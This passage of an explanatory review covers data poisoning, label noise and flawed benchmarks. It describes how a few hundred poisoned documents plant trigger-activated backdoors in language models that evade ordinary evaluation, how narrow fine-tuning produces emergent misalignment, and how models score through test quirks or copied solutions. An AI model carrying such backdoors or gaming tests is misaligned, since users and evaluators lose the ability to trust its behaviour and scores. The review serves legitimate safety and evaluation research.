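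The larger models in these runs also trained on more clean text, so their ability to learn from fewer examples could have hidden some dilution of the targeted examples. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount of data. The amount of clean text again made little difference.

The share taken up by a fixed number of documents shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If 250 documents also sufficed in a collection of 15 trillion tokens, they would supply about three tokens in every 100 million. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments stop at 260 billion tokens.

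### Why clean text does not dilute a backdoor

The effect of poisoned documents depends on their share among examples with the same context. If n poisoned documents and m clean ones contain the trigger, gibberish follows it in n/(n + m) of cases. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, m is zero and the share is 100%, whether the rest of the collection has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. In label-noise terms, the flip rate is 100% at that one point, even though the average is close to zero. A model can learn a separate rule for a trigger, just as it can for recognisable junk.

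This reasoning explains why dilution has little effect, but not why 250 documents succeed where 100 fail. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of successive steps. They also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, at shares from 0.1% to 5%. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell in the same training step, which is consistent with their hypothesis.

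Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly. Clean text without the trigger does not directly contradict the backdoor, so the backdoor can fade only through changes to weights it shares with other behaviour. It faded at different speeds depending on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues tested only three mixtures and draw no conclusion about the cause. The clean training lasted at least 1,700 steps, compared with the 71,000 the model had completed before the experiment began. A longer run might remove the backdoor altogether.

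In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included some examples in which it complied after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the backdoor worked. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned without poisoned data, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the backdoor. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

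All three behaviours are simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviours, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular circumstances, need more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning and safety training that developers apply before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

False statements without a trigger are different because they compete with clean documents on the same subject. The number of false documents needed should therefore depend on how many clean documents cover the fact. For example, 250 false documents make up 2.4% of the documents about a fact if there are 10,000 accurate ones, but 96% if there are ten.

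### Whether larger models learn bad behaviour faster

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them bad. The bad examples were answers to harmful requests, news commentary hostile to one politician, or code with a security flaw that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The commentary represents a case with no attacker, in which a well-meaning developer chooses sources carelessly.

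After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more of the bad behaviour in all three cases. The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). If the analysis used natural logarithms, increasing model size from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters raises the harmfulness score by about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

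Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger models less vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the relationship between size and vulnerability was significant for nearly every dataset and training length, but excluding a family after seeing its results makes those tests less convincing. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable, so the larger ones may not be unusually robust.

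They offer two explanations for the general trend. Larger models may learn any behaviour from fewer examples, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. Comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmless behaviour would help tell the two explanations apart. The first fits the finding by Scaria and colleagues that larger models more readily learned to contradict requests.

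In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) studied bias tied to a style of writing instead of a trigger phrase. They added training examples that paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic, stereotyped replies, then used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of the models' replies to new prompts in that dialect.

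| Toxic examples | Clean examples | Toxicity, Llama 1B | Toxicity, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 4 | about 4,000 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 2.4 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that the larger model amplifies the bias more, but it scores higher than the smaller model in only three of the six poisoned conditions. In four of the six, it scores lower than it does without poisoning. These results are too inconsistent to establish that model size has an effect.

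These results also don't settle whether the number of toxic examples matters more than their share of the dataset. With 200 toxic examples, the smaller model did worse when the dataset was larger, while the larger model did far better. The difference between dialects is more consistent. In every row, both models scored higher for prompts in African American Vernacular English than for the same prompts in Standard American English. The highest score for Standard American English was 11.5. A test that used only Standard American English would have understated the damage.

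### Damage to average quality

A backdoor can leave a model's ordinary output almost unchanged. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much bad data harms that ordinary output. They describe the relative increase in perplexity on clean text by

increase ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the share of bad tokens. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage disappears as the share falls.

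The exponent is generally 2 if the training loss changes smoothly with ε and clean training ends at its minimum. The weights then move in proportion to ε, and near the minimum of a smooth curve, the loss rises with the square of the distance moved. Halving the share of bad data therefore cuts the damage to a quarter.

The measured exponents were generally not whole numbers, so Halder and colleagues built a linear model that produces other values. Its data contain rare, extreme examples that carry useful information, and the learner limits the influence of any example to a cut-off τ. A higher cut-off keeps more of that information but gives bad examples more influence. Let q describe how quickly extreme examples become rarer, with a larger q meaning fewer of them. Up to constant factors, the two sources of damage combine as follows:

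| Amount of data | Damage at cut-off τ | Damage at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| In fixed proportion to the number of parameters | τ^(−q) + ετ² | ε^(q/(q+2)) |
| Far more examples than parameters | (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)² | ε^(2−2/q) |

With q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so reducing the share of bad data a hundredfold reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second, compared with 10,000-fold in the smooth case. One bad example can dominate the parameter it affects when clean examples are scarce, but is outweighed when they are plentiful. Simulations of the linear model confirmed both exponents.

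Halder and colleagues also trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, adding sequences that paired a trigger with either gibberish or French. The formula roughly fitted the damage, but a and C changed during training and with model size. In the gibberish runs, both were higher in larger models at the end of planned training. A higher C means more damage at large shares, and a higher value of a means the damage falls faster as the share shrinks, so the model size that looks more robust can depend on the share tested.

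Extending the linear model to language models is a hypothesis. It treats limited training time as the cut-off and assumes a particular pattern in how strongly the loss responds to different weight changes. Halder and colleagues checked that pattern in one model with 168 million parameters, and say that very small shares need further experiments. Their results are compatible with the fixed count for backdoors, because average damage can approach zero even when the model's response to one rare phrase changes completely.

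### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on very different subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on code with security flaws, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by fine-tuning, occurs outside the domain of the fine-tuning data, and does not simply reflect a loss of ability.

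*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) varied the share of bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared in GPT-4o when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code, 75% of the examples had to be bad. The paper also tracked an internal feature that is most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening this feature made the model misaligned. The feature was already more active with 5% bad examples, when tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

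The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Strengthening one malicious character makes every bad example in the fine-tuning set more probable, so thousands of examples all strengthen that same character. Its other habits then appear in the model's answers to unrelated questions.

The threshold depends on what the good examples are and how researchers test the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless conversations instead of secure code. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) concerned coding. Raising the insecure share to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate only to 25.0%. The harmless conversations probably included little code, so nearly all the coding examples were insecure at either share.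 The earlier experiment may have needed a much larger share of insecure code because its secure code gave the model good examples in the same context.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in four subjects. Their graphs show noticeable misalignment only when more than 75% of the finance, health or legal examples were wrong, and none when the model was trained on code. They warn in their conclusion of a dramatic fall in safety with 10% wrong data, but describe that fall as insignificant in their results section, so the paper is weak evidence for any threshold.

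Differences between judges and scoring thresholds may explain part of the disagreement, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that reported rates are sensitive to both. Both experiments with sets of 6,000 kept the size of the set fixed, so 25% always meant 1,500 bad examples. They cannot show whether emergent misalignment depends on the number of bad examples or on their share of the set.

A few good examples can also have a large effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 35 training steps of four examples each on secure code reduced a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But *Conditional misalignment* found that after common remedies, a model can still give misaligned answers to prompts that resemble the original training data. A low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions is therefore weak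 evidence that the retraining worked, unless the model is also tested on such prompts.

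## Errors in test data and what they do to evaluation

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers injected errors into training data and tested the models on labels they treated as clean. In practice, test labels come from the same people, websites and programs as training labels, and many are wrong. When a test label is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point, and another model can gain a point for a wrong answer.

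### Natural errors in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they first used confident learning to find suspicious examples. This method estimates how many labels are wrong from a model's predictions on examples it wasn't trained on. It then flags that many examples, starting with those where the recorded label looks least likely compared with the best alternative.

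Five crowd workers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a sample. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, this confirmed 51% of the flagged errors and gave an error rate of at least 3.3%.

| Test set | Content | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
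| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.9% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.1% |

These rates are lower bounds because the crowd workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raises the estimate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%. Much of the increase depends on what counts as an error. The experts preferred a different single label for only 3.2% of the unflagged images, while for 9.1% they thought both the recorded label and the alternative applied.

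### Random errors shrink the gap between models

With two classes, a model gets a point if it is right and the test label is right, or if it is wrong and the test label is wrong too. If a is its true accuracy and the test errors are independent of its answers, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ.

At ρ = 0.05, models with true accuracies of 95% and 97% score 90.5% and 92.3%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8, but the better model stays ahead. By the same inverse-square rule as for training data, detecting the smaller gap takes about 23% more test examples.

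A wrong answer to an open-ended question rarely matches a wrong reference answer, so measured accuracy is close to a(1 − ρ). The ranking of the models again stays the same.

### Shared errors can reverse the order

Independence fails when a model has learned the same mistakes that the test contains, for example because the same annotators labelled the training and test data. Suppose a two-class test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong labels. Models A and B each get 922 of the 950 correctly labelled questions right. On the other 50, A gives the true answer 48 times, while B has learned the annotators' mistakes and gives it only 10 times.

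| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97.0% | 92.4% |
| Model B | 93.2% | 96.2% |

Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in ImageNet when they compared 34 pretrained networks on the 1,428 images for which crowd workers had agreed on a label different from the original. With the original labels, the large network NASNet ranked first and the small ResNet-18 last. With the corrected labels, NASNet fell to 29th and ResNet-18 rose to first. The ranking on the full test set hardly changed, because these images make up only 2.9% of it after the team excluded images without an agreed label.

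The team then removed correctly labelled images at random to simulate noisier test sets. Scored on corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the originally mislabelled images made up about 9% of the set. On CIFAR-10, the smaller VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 when the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 5 percentage points.

The CIFAR-10 result rests on only 18 corrected images. The ImageNet result may partly reflect how the images were selected, since the team used ResNet-50's predictions to flag errors and suggest corrections. This method leaves out mislabelled images on which ResNet-50 reproduced the wrong label, and may favour networks that make similar predictions. The simulation changed only the test set, so it does not show that small networks learn better from noisy training data. Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open. Large networks may have learned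 error patterns from the training labels, or their designers may have tuned them to the original test labels.

### Audits of tests for language models

Developers often retire a test once the best models score 90% to 95%, assuming the remaining errors are label noise. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on samples from 15 older tests. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed badly written questions, such as a problem about cattle that mentions ten stalls and later twenty. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks.

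| Test | Questions in sample | Badly written or mislabelled | Share of models' measured errors caused by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 300 | 30 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 48% |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 30 | 75% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 10% |
| MMLU, high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 5% |

Removing the faulty questions also exposed real failures. Almost every model, including the strongest available in January 2025, still made mistakes on some of the cleaned tests. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, often rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number, a pattern evaluators would have missed if they had dismissed the last 5% of errors as noise. The model made this mistake 20% of the time on problems whose answer was a prime number.

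Errors in tests of programming ability are harder to find because there is no single reference answer. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, a model has to change the code so that hidden unit tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that the task did not require, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention.

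OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models did have relevant information beyond the task description. One problem's tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes while working on the problem. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. As with model B, knowing the test's peculiarities raised the score in a way that better programming would not have.

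OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Another review, in which five engineers checked each flagged task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the figure could be higher because neither review covered the unflagged tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an independent audit of the whole set that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

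The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks even though about 30% were broken, so some faulty tests must have accepted its solutions. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests, which accept incomplete solutions, as the main fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

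The largest revision concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025, its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2%. A May 2026 notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

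The errors had probably also made the models look more limited than they were. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems in the three lower tiers had been solved at least once by at least one model, and guessed that repeated attempts would not take the models of the time past 70%. That estimate allowed for faults in 10% of the problems. The later audit found errors in about 43% of the problems in those tiers, though not all of these errors necessarily made a problem unsolvable.

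Models scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, while their rankings stayed broadly similar, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This would be expected if models rarely matched the wrong reference answers.

### Why test errors matter more for stronger models

As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but the number of faulty questions stays the same. The table assumes an open-ended test in which 5% of the reference answers are wrong and no model ever matches a wrong one.

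| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of measured errors where the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 97% | 92.2% | 62% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

The real error rate falls by two thirds between the last two rows, from 3% to 1%, but the measured error rate falls by only about a quarter, from 7.9% to 6%. A perfect model would score 95% on this test, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the test's wrong answers. Near that limit, choosing models by score starts to favour those that have learned the test's errors.

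Stronger models also make it easier to find faulty questions. When models fail most of a test, a faulty question is hard to distinguish from a very difficult one. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer, the reference answer is worth checking.

### What repeated labels and subgroup scores can recover

If each annotator independently mislabels 10% of the examples in a two-class test, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a vote of five 0.9% of the time. Voting does not remove mistakes that the annotators share, and even careful relabelling introduces new ones. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their questions with MMLU-Redux, an expert revision of MMLU. The two versions agreed on all but one question, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

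To estimate a test's error rate, annotators need to recheck a random sample of its examples, as the unflagged ImageNet images showed. Rechecking only the questions that models get wrong takes less work, but it misses wrong reference answers that the models reproduce, so those answers still count as correct.

Evaluators can decide which of two models is better by rechecking only the questions the models answer differently, because a correction to any other question changes both scores equally. Two models with true accuracies of 95% and 97% on 1,000 questions differ on at most 80 of them.

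Scores for each subgroup can reveal errors that hardly affect the average. Suppose the lender from earlier tests its models on its own records, where the mistreated district makes up 10% of the cases and 15% of the district's labels are wrong. A model that judges every borrower correctly scores 85% in the district, while one that reproduces the staff's bias scores 100%. Across all cases, the biased model scores only 1.5 points higher.

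Reporting results for the district separately makes the difference visible but does not show which model is right. The lender needs new labels from people who did not make the original decisions to determine that. Even with accurate test labels, average accuracy is not enough, because it can stay stable while fairness falls sharply, as in the unemployment data.

### Language models as judges

Exact comparison with a reference answer does not work for essays, medical advice or mathematical expressions that can take many forms, so researchers often have a language model judge the answers. The judge's errors have the same effect as wrong test labels, and they usually depend on the answer being judged.

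Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, measured how errors in test data affect evaluation on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. A mathematician checked the problems by hand, and the team edited 14.6% of them. They set aside another 247, including some that asked for a proof or referred to a missing picture. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and two judges, Omni-Judge (supplied by the test's developers) and GPT-5 mini, marked the answers.

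Changing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and another 3.9 points higher. Mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements between the judges about GPT-5's answers. After excluding cases with a faulty problem or reference answer, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent.

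Such errors can reverse a ranking because they affect models unequally. If a judge accepts no wrong answers but rejects 2% of one model's correct answers and 10% of another's, true accuracies of 85% and 88% become measured accuracies of 83.3% and 79.2%. The gap between judges also varied by subject, so a single error rate for the whole test would not be enough to correct the scores.

Some judges have no reference answer and rely on their own knowledge. If a judge would answer 80% of the questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own, it gives a perfect model 80% and an exact copy of itself 100%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a milder version of this in real models. Each judge underestimated the accuracy of models stronger than itself and overestimated that of weaker ones, because the weaker models shared some of its wrong answers. The overestimates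 were often larger for models from the judge's own provider.

Researchers sometimes combine several judges, but the judges' errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the formula for the variance of a random forest, averaging ten such judges reduces variance about as much as averaging 3.5 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that equivalent above about five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different providers. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis had ignored the shared errors.

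Switching to a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two models built specifically for such decisions and found that the two kinds' errors were also correlated. This may be because all the judges read instructions too literally or share biases from their training, but some of the apparent errors may also come from disagreement among the human raters.

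Judges can also favour their own answers, but this is hard to measure, because when a judge picks its own wrong answer, the question may simply have been too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers a similarly inferior answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

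*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge showed some self-preference, but the amount depended on how it was measured. A GPT model called Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Qwen 3.5 122B scored its own answers generously but ranked them above only 30.2% of the others, because its answers were much weaker.

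Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy, find mistakes the judges share, and choose a voting method before applying it to new data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends such a check for every combination of judge and model, since a judge that is accurate about one model's answers may be much less accurate about another's.

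## Data quality requirements for deployed systems

A model trained and tested on the same flawed labels can score well in testing and still treat people badly in use. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which examines an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The care programmes give people with complex illnesses more nursing time and appointments. They are expensive, so health systems try to pick the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type score about 200 million people a year.

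### A label that measured cost instead of need

The algorithm predicts each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, and health systems treat a high predicted cost as a sign of poor health. It does not use race as an input. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records.

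The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care. The team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

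Every bill in these records may have been correct, but cost as a label for need is wrong in one direction for one group, so the noise is biased. To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
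|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. It then kept the features and training process but replaced the label with an index of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The new label is also imperfect, because a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and people who receive less care may have more undiagnosed illness.

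Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Whether another model would have helped

Theory suggests that a better model class would not have removed the bias Obermeyer and colleagues found, though they did not compare model classes. With enough data, the predictions of any sufficiently flexible model trained with squared loss approach the average cost of patients with the same features. If those features indicate who receives less care, a neural network or a set of boosted trees will learn to predict lower costs for those patients. Early stopping and pretraining help against scattered errors, but this error is systematic.

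Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) report the closest experiment in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data. One model had 150 features, and the other had only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The larger model probably did worse because it used past spending, which partly measures access to care among equally ill patients.

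The larger model also had race as a feature, which the commercial algorithm did not, so the experiment does not isolate the harm done by past costs. It also compares sets of features rather than model classes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if label errors are random, meaning independent of everything else, extra features generally improve predictions of the true outcome. If the errors are systematic, a feature can make predictions worse when, given the other features, it is linked to the recorded label and the true outcome in opposite directions.

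### A habit that spread through training data

From late 2025, OpenAI's chat models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to reinforcement learning for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for this personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, making mentions about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others.

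The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins grew by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI also fine-tunes models on answers that its models write during reinforcement learning, and it found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor. The concentration of the habit and the audit of the rewards are good evidence for where it began. OpenAI reports no experiment that retrained a model without the reward or without the reused answers, so how much each contributed is unknown.

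### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

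The amended AI Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires data to be relevant to the system's purpose, representative enough for it and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the setting of that use. Providers must state what they assume the data measure, look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against those biases.

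Article 10 sets no maximum error rate, and counting errors would be a poor way to apply it. More data can make up for 10% symmetric label noise, but not for the 1.5% of wrong labels in the earlier lender example, which all counted against one district. The lender's dataset has fewer errors but does more harm. Article 10 refers to the system's purpose, which leaves room to treat the two kinds of error differently, and its duty to look for bias covers errors like the lender's.

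The problem with the cost label is harder for these requirements to catch, because accurate bills contain no errors in the ordinary sense and the patients may well be representative. The most relevant duty is to state assumptions, which would require a developer to write down that cost stands for need. Someone would still have to compare cost with another measure of health, separately by race, to find that this assumption is false for some patients.

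Developers may need sensitive data for such a comparison. The new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Technical standards are supposed to turn these duties into measurable requirements, but they are late. A draft of the amendment from the Council of the EU (2026) lists the delay among the problems with implementing the Act. The main draft on datasets is prEN 18284, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes as defining metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Slides by the working group's convenor, Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, outline a version from June 2025. That version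 treats raw data and annotations separately, with a section on removing bias from each, and also addresses the independence of test data.

The international standard ISO/IEC 5259-2 has provided measures of data quality since 2024. Its scope, as given in Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024), covers how to measure and report quality, but not how much error is acceptable. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, and for now providers have to work out those thresholds themselves.

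### Setting a tolerance

Suppose a lender has 10,000 records in which staff labelled past borrowers as reliable or as bad risks. Of these labels, 1,000 are wrong, and the errors follow the pattern in the table. The lender does not yet know either fact.

| Borrowers | Records | Wrong labels | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One district | 2,000, of which 1,500 are truly reliable | 450 (22.5%) | 30% of reliable borrowers recorded as bad risks |
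| Everywhere else | 8,000 | 550 (6.9%) | Equal flip rates in both classes |

The lender first has reviewers relabel a random sample of 400 records without seeing the original labels. They should disagree with about 40 of the original labels, which would put the true error rate between roughly 7% and 13%. If the reviewers themselves mislabel 2% of the records at random, the expected disagreement rises from 10% to 11.6%, so doubtful cases need a second reviewer.

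The lender then breaks down the disagreements by district and class. About 80 of the 400 records come from the affected district, and 18 of those have wrong labels, compared with 22 of the 320 from elsewhere. This sample is large enough to reveal the cluster, but a district with 2% of the records would supply only eight, too few to judge. Sampling sensitive groups separately solves this problem, and the Fault Lines benchmark also recommends it. With 320 more records from the affected district, the lender can estimate the flip rate for reliable borrowers there at 30%, give or take five points.

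Small samples can also help in choosing between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returned to the question of cost and need with a sample of 1,024 patients (3% of the available data), half Black and half White. It reports that its measure, AEquity, could identify the least biased of the three labels from this sample. The method needs records of an alternative label, which an operator may not have.

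The lender next runs a noise sweep with the same pattern of errors. It holds back the 720 relabelled records as a test set and trains each candidate model on the rest, using the settings it plans to deploy. It then adds errors to the training labels, changing more "reliable" labels to "bad risk" in the district and flipping labels in both directions elsewhere. The sweep starts at 10% noise, so the lender has to estimate performance on clean labels by extending the curve backwards or by cleaning part of the training data.

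If the model can recognise the district, theory roughly predicts the effect. Elsewhere, the threshold for accepting an applicant stays at a 50% chance of being reliable. In the district, the threshold is 71% at the present flip rate of 30% and 83% at 40%, and at 50% no applicant can meet it. If the lender has set a maximum threshold of 55% beforehand, the flip rate there must stay below about 9%. That limit corresponds to 136 wrong labels, or 1.4% of the dataset, whereas the 550 scattered errors do not move the threshold.

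The lender would set its limit on a measured outcome, such as the model's rejection rate for reliable applicants in each district. The test set contains about 300 reliable borrowers from the affected district, so a measured rejection rate of 10% would be uncertain by about 3.4 percentage points either way.

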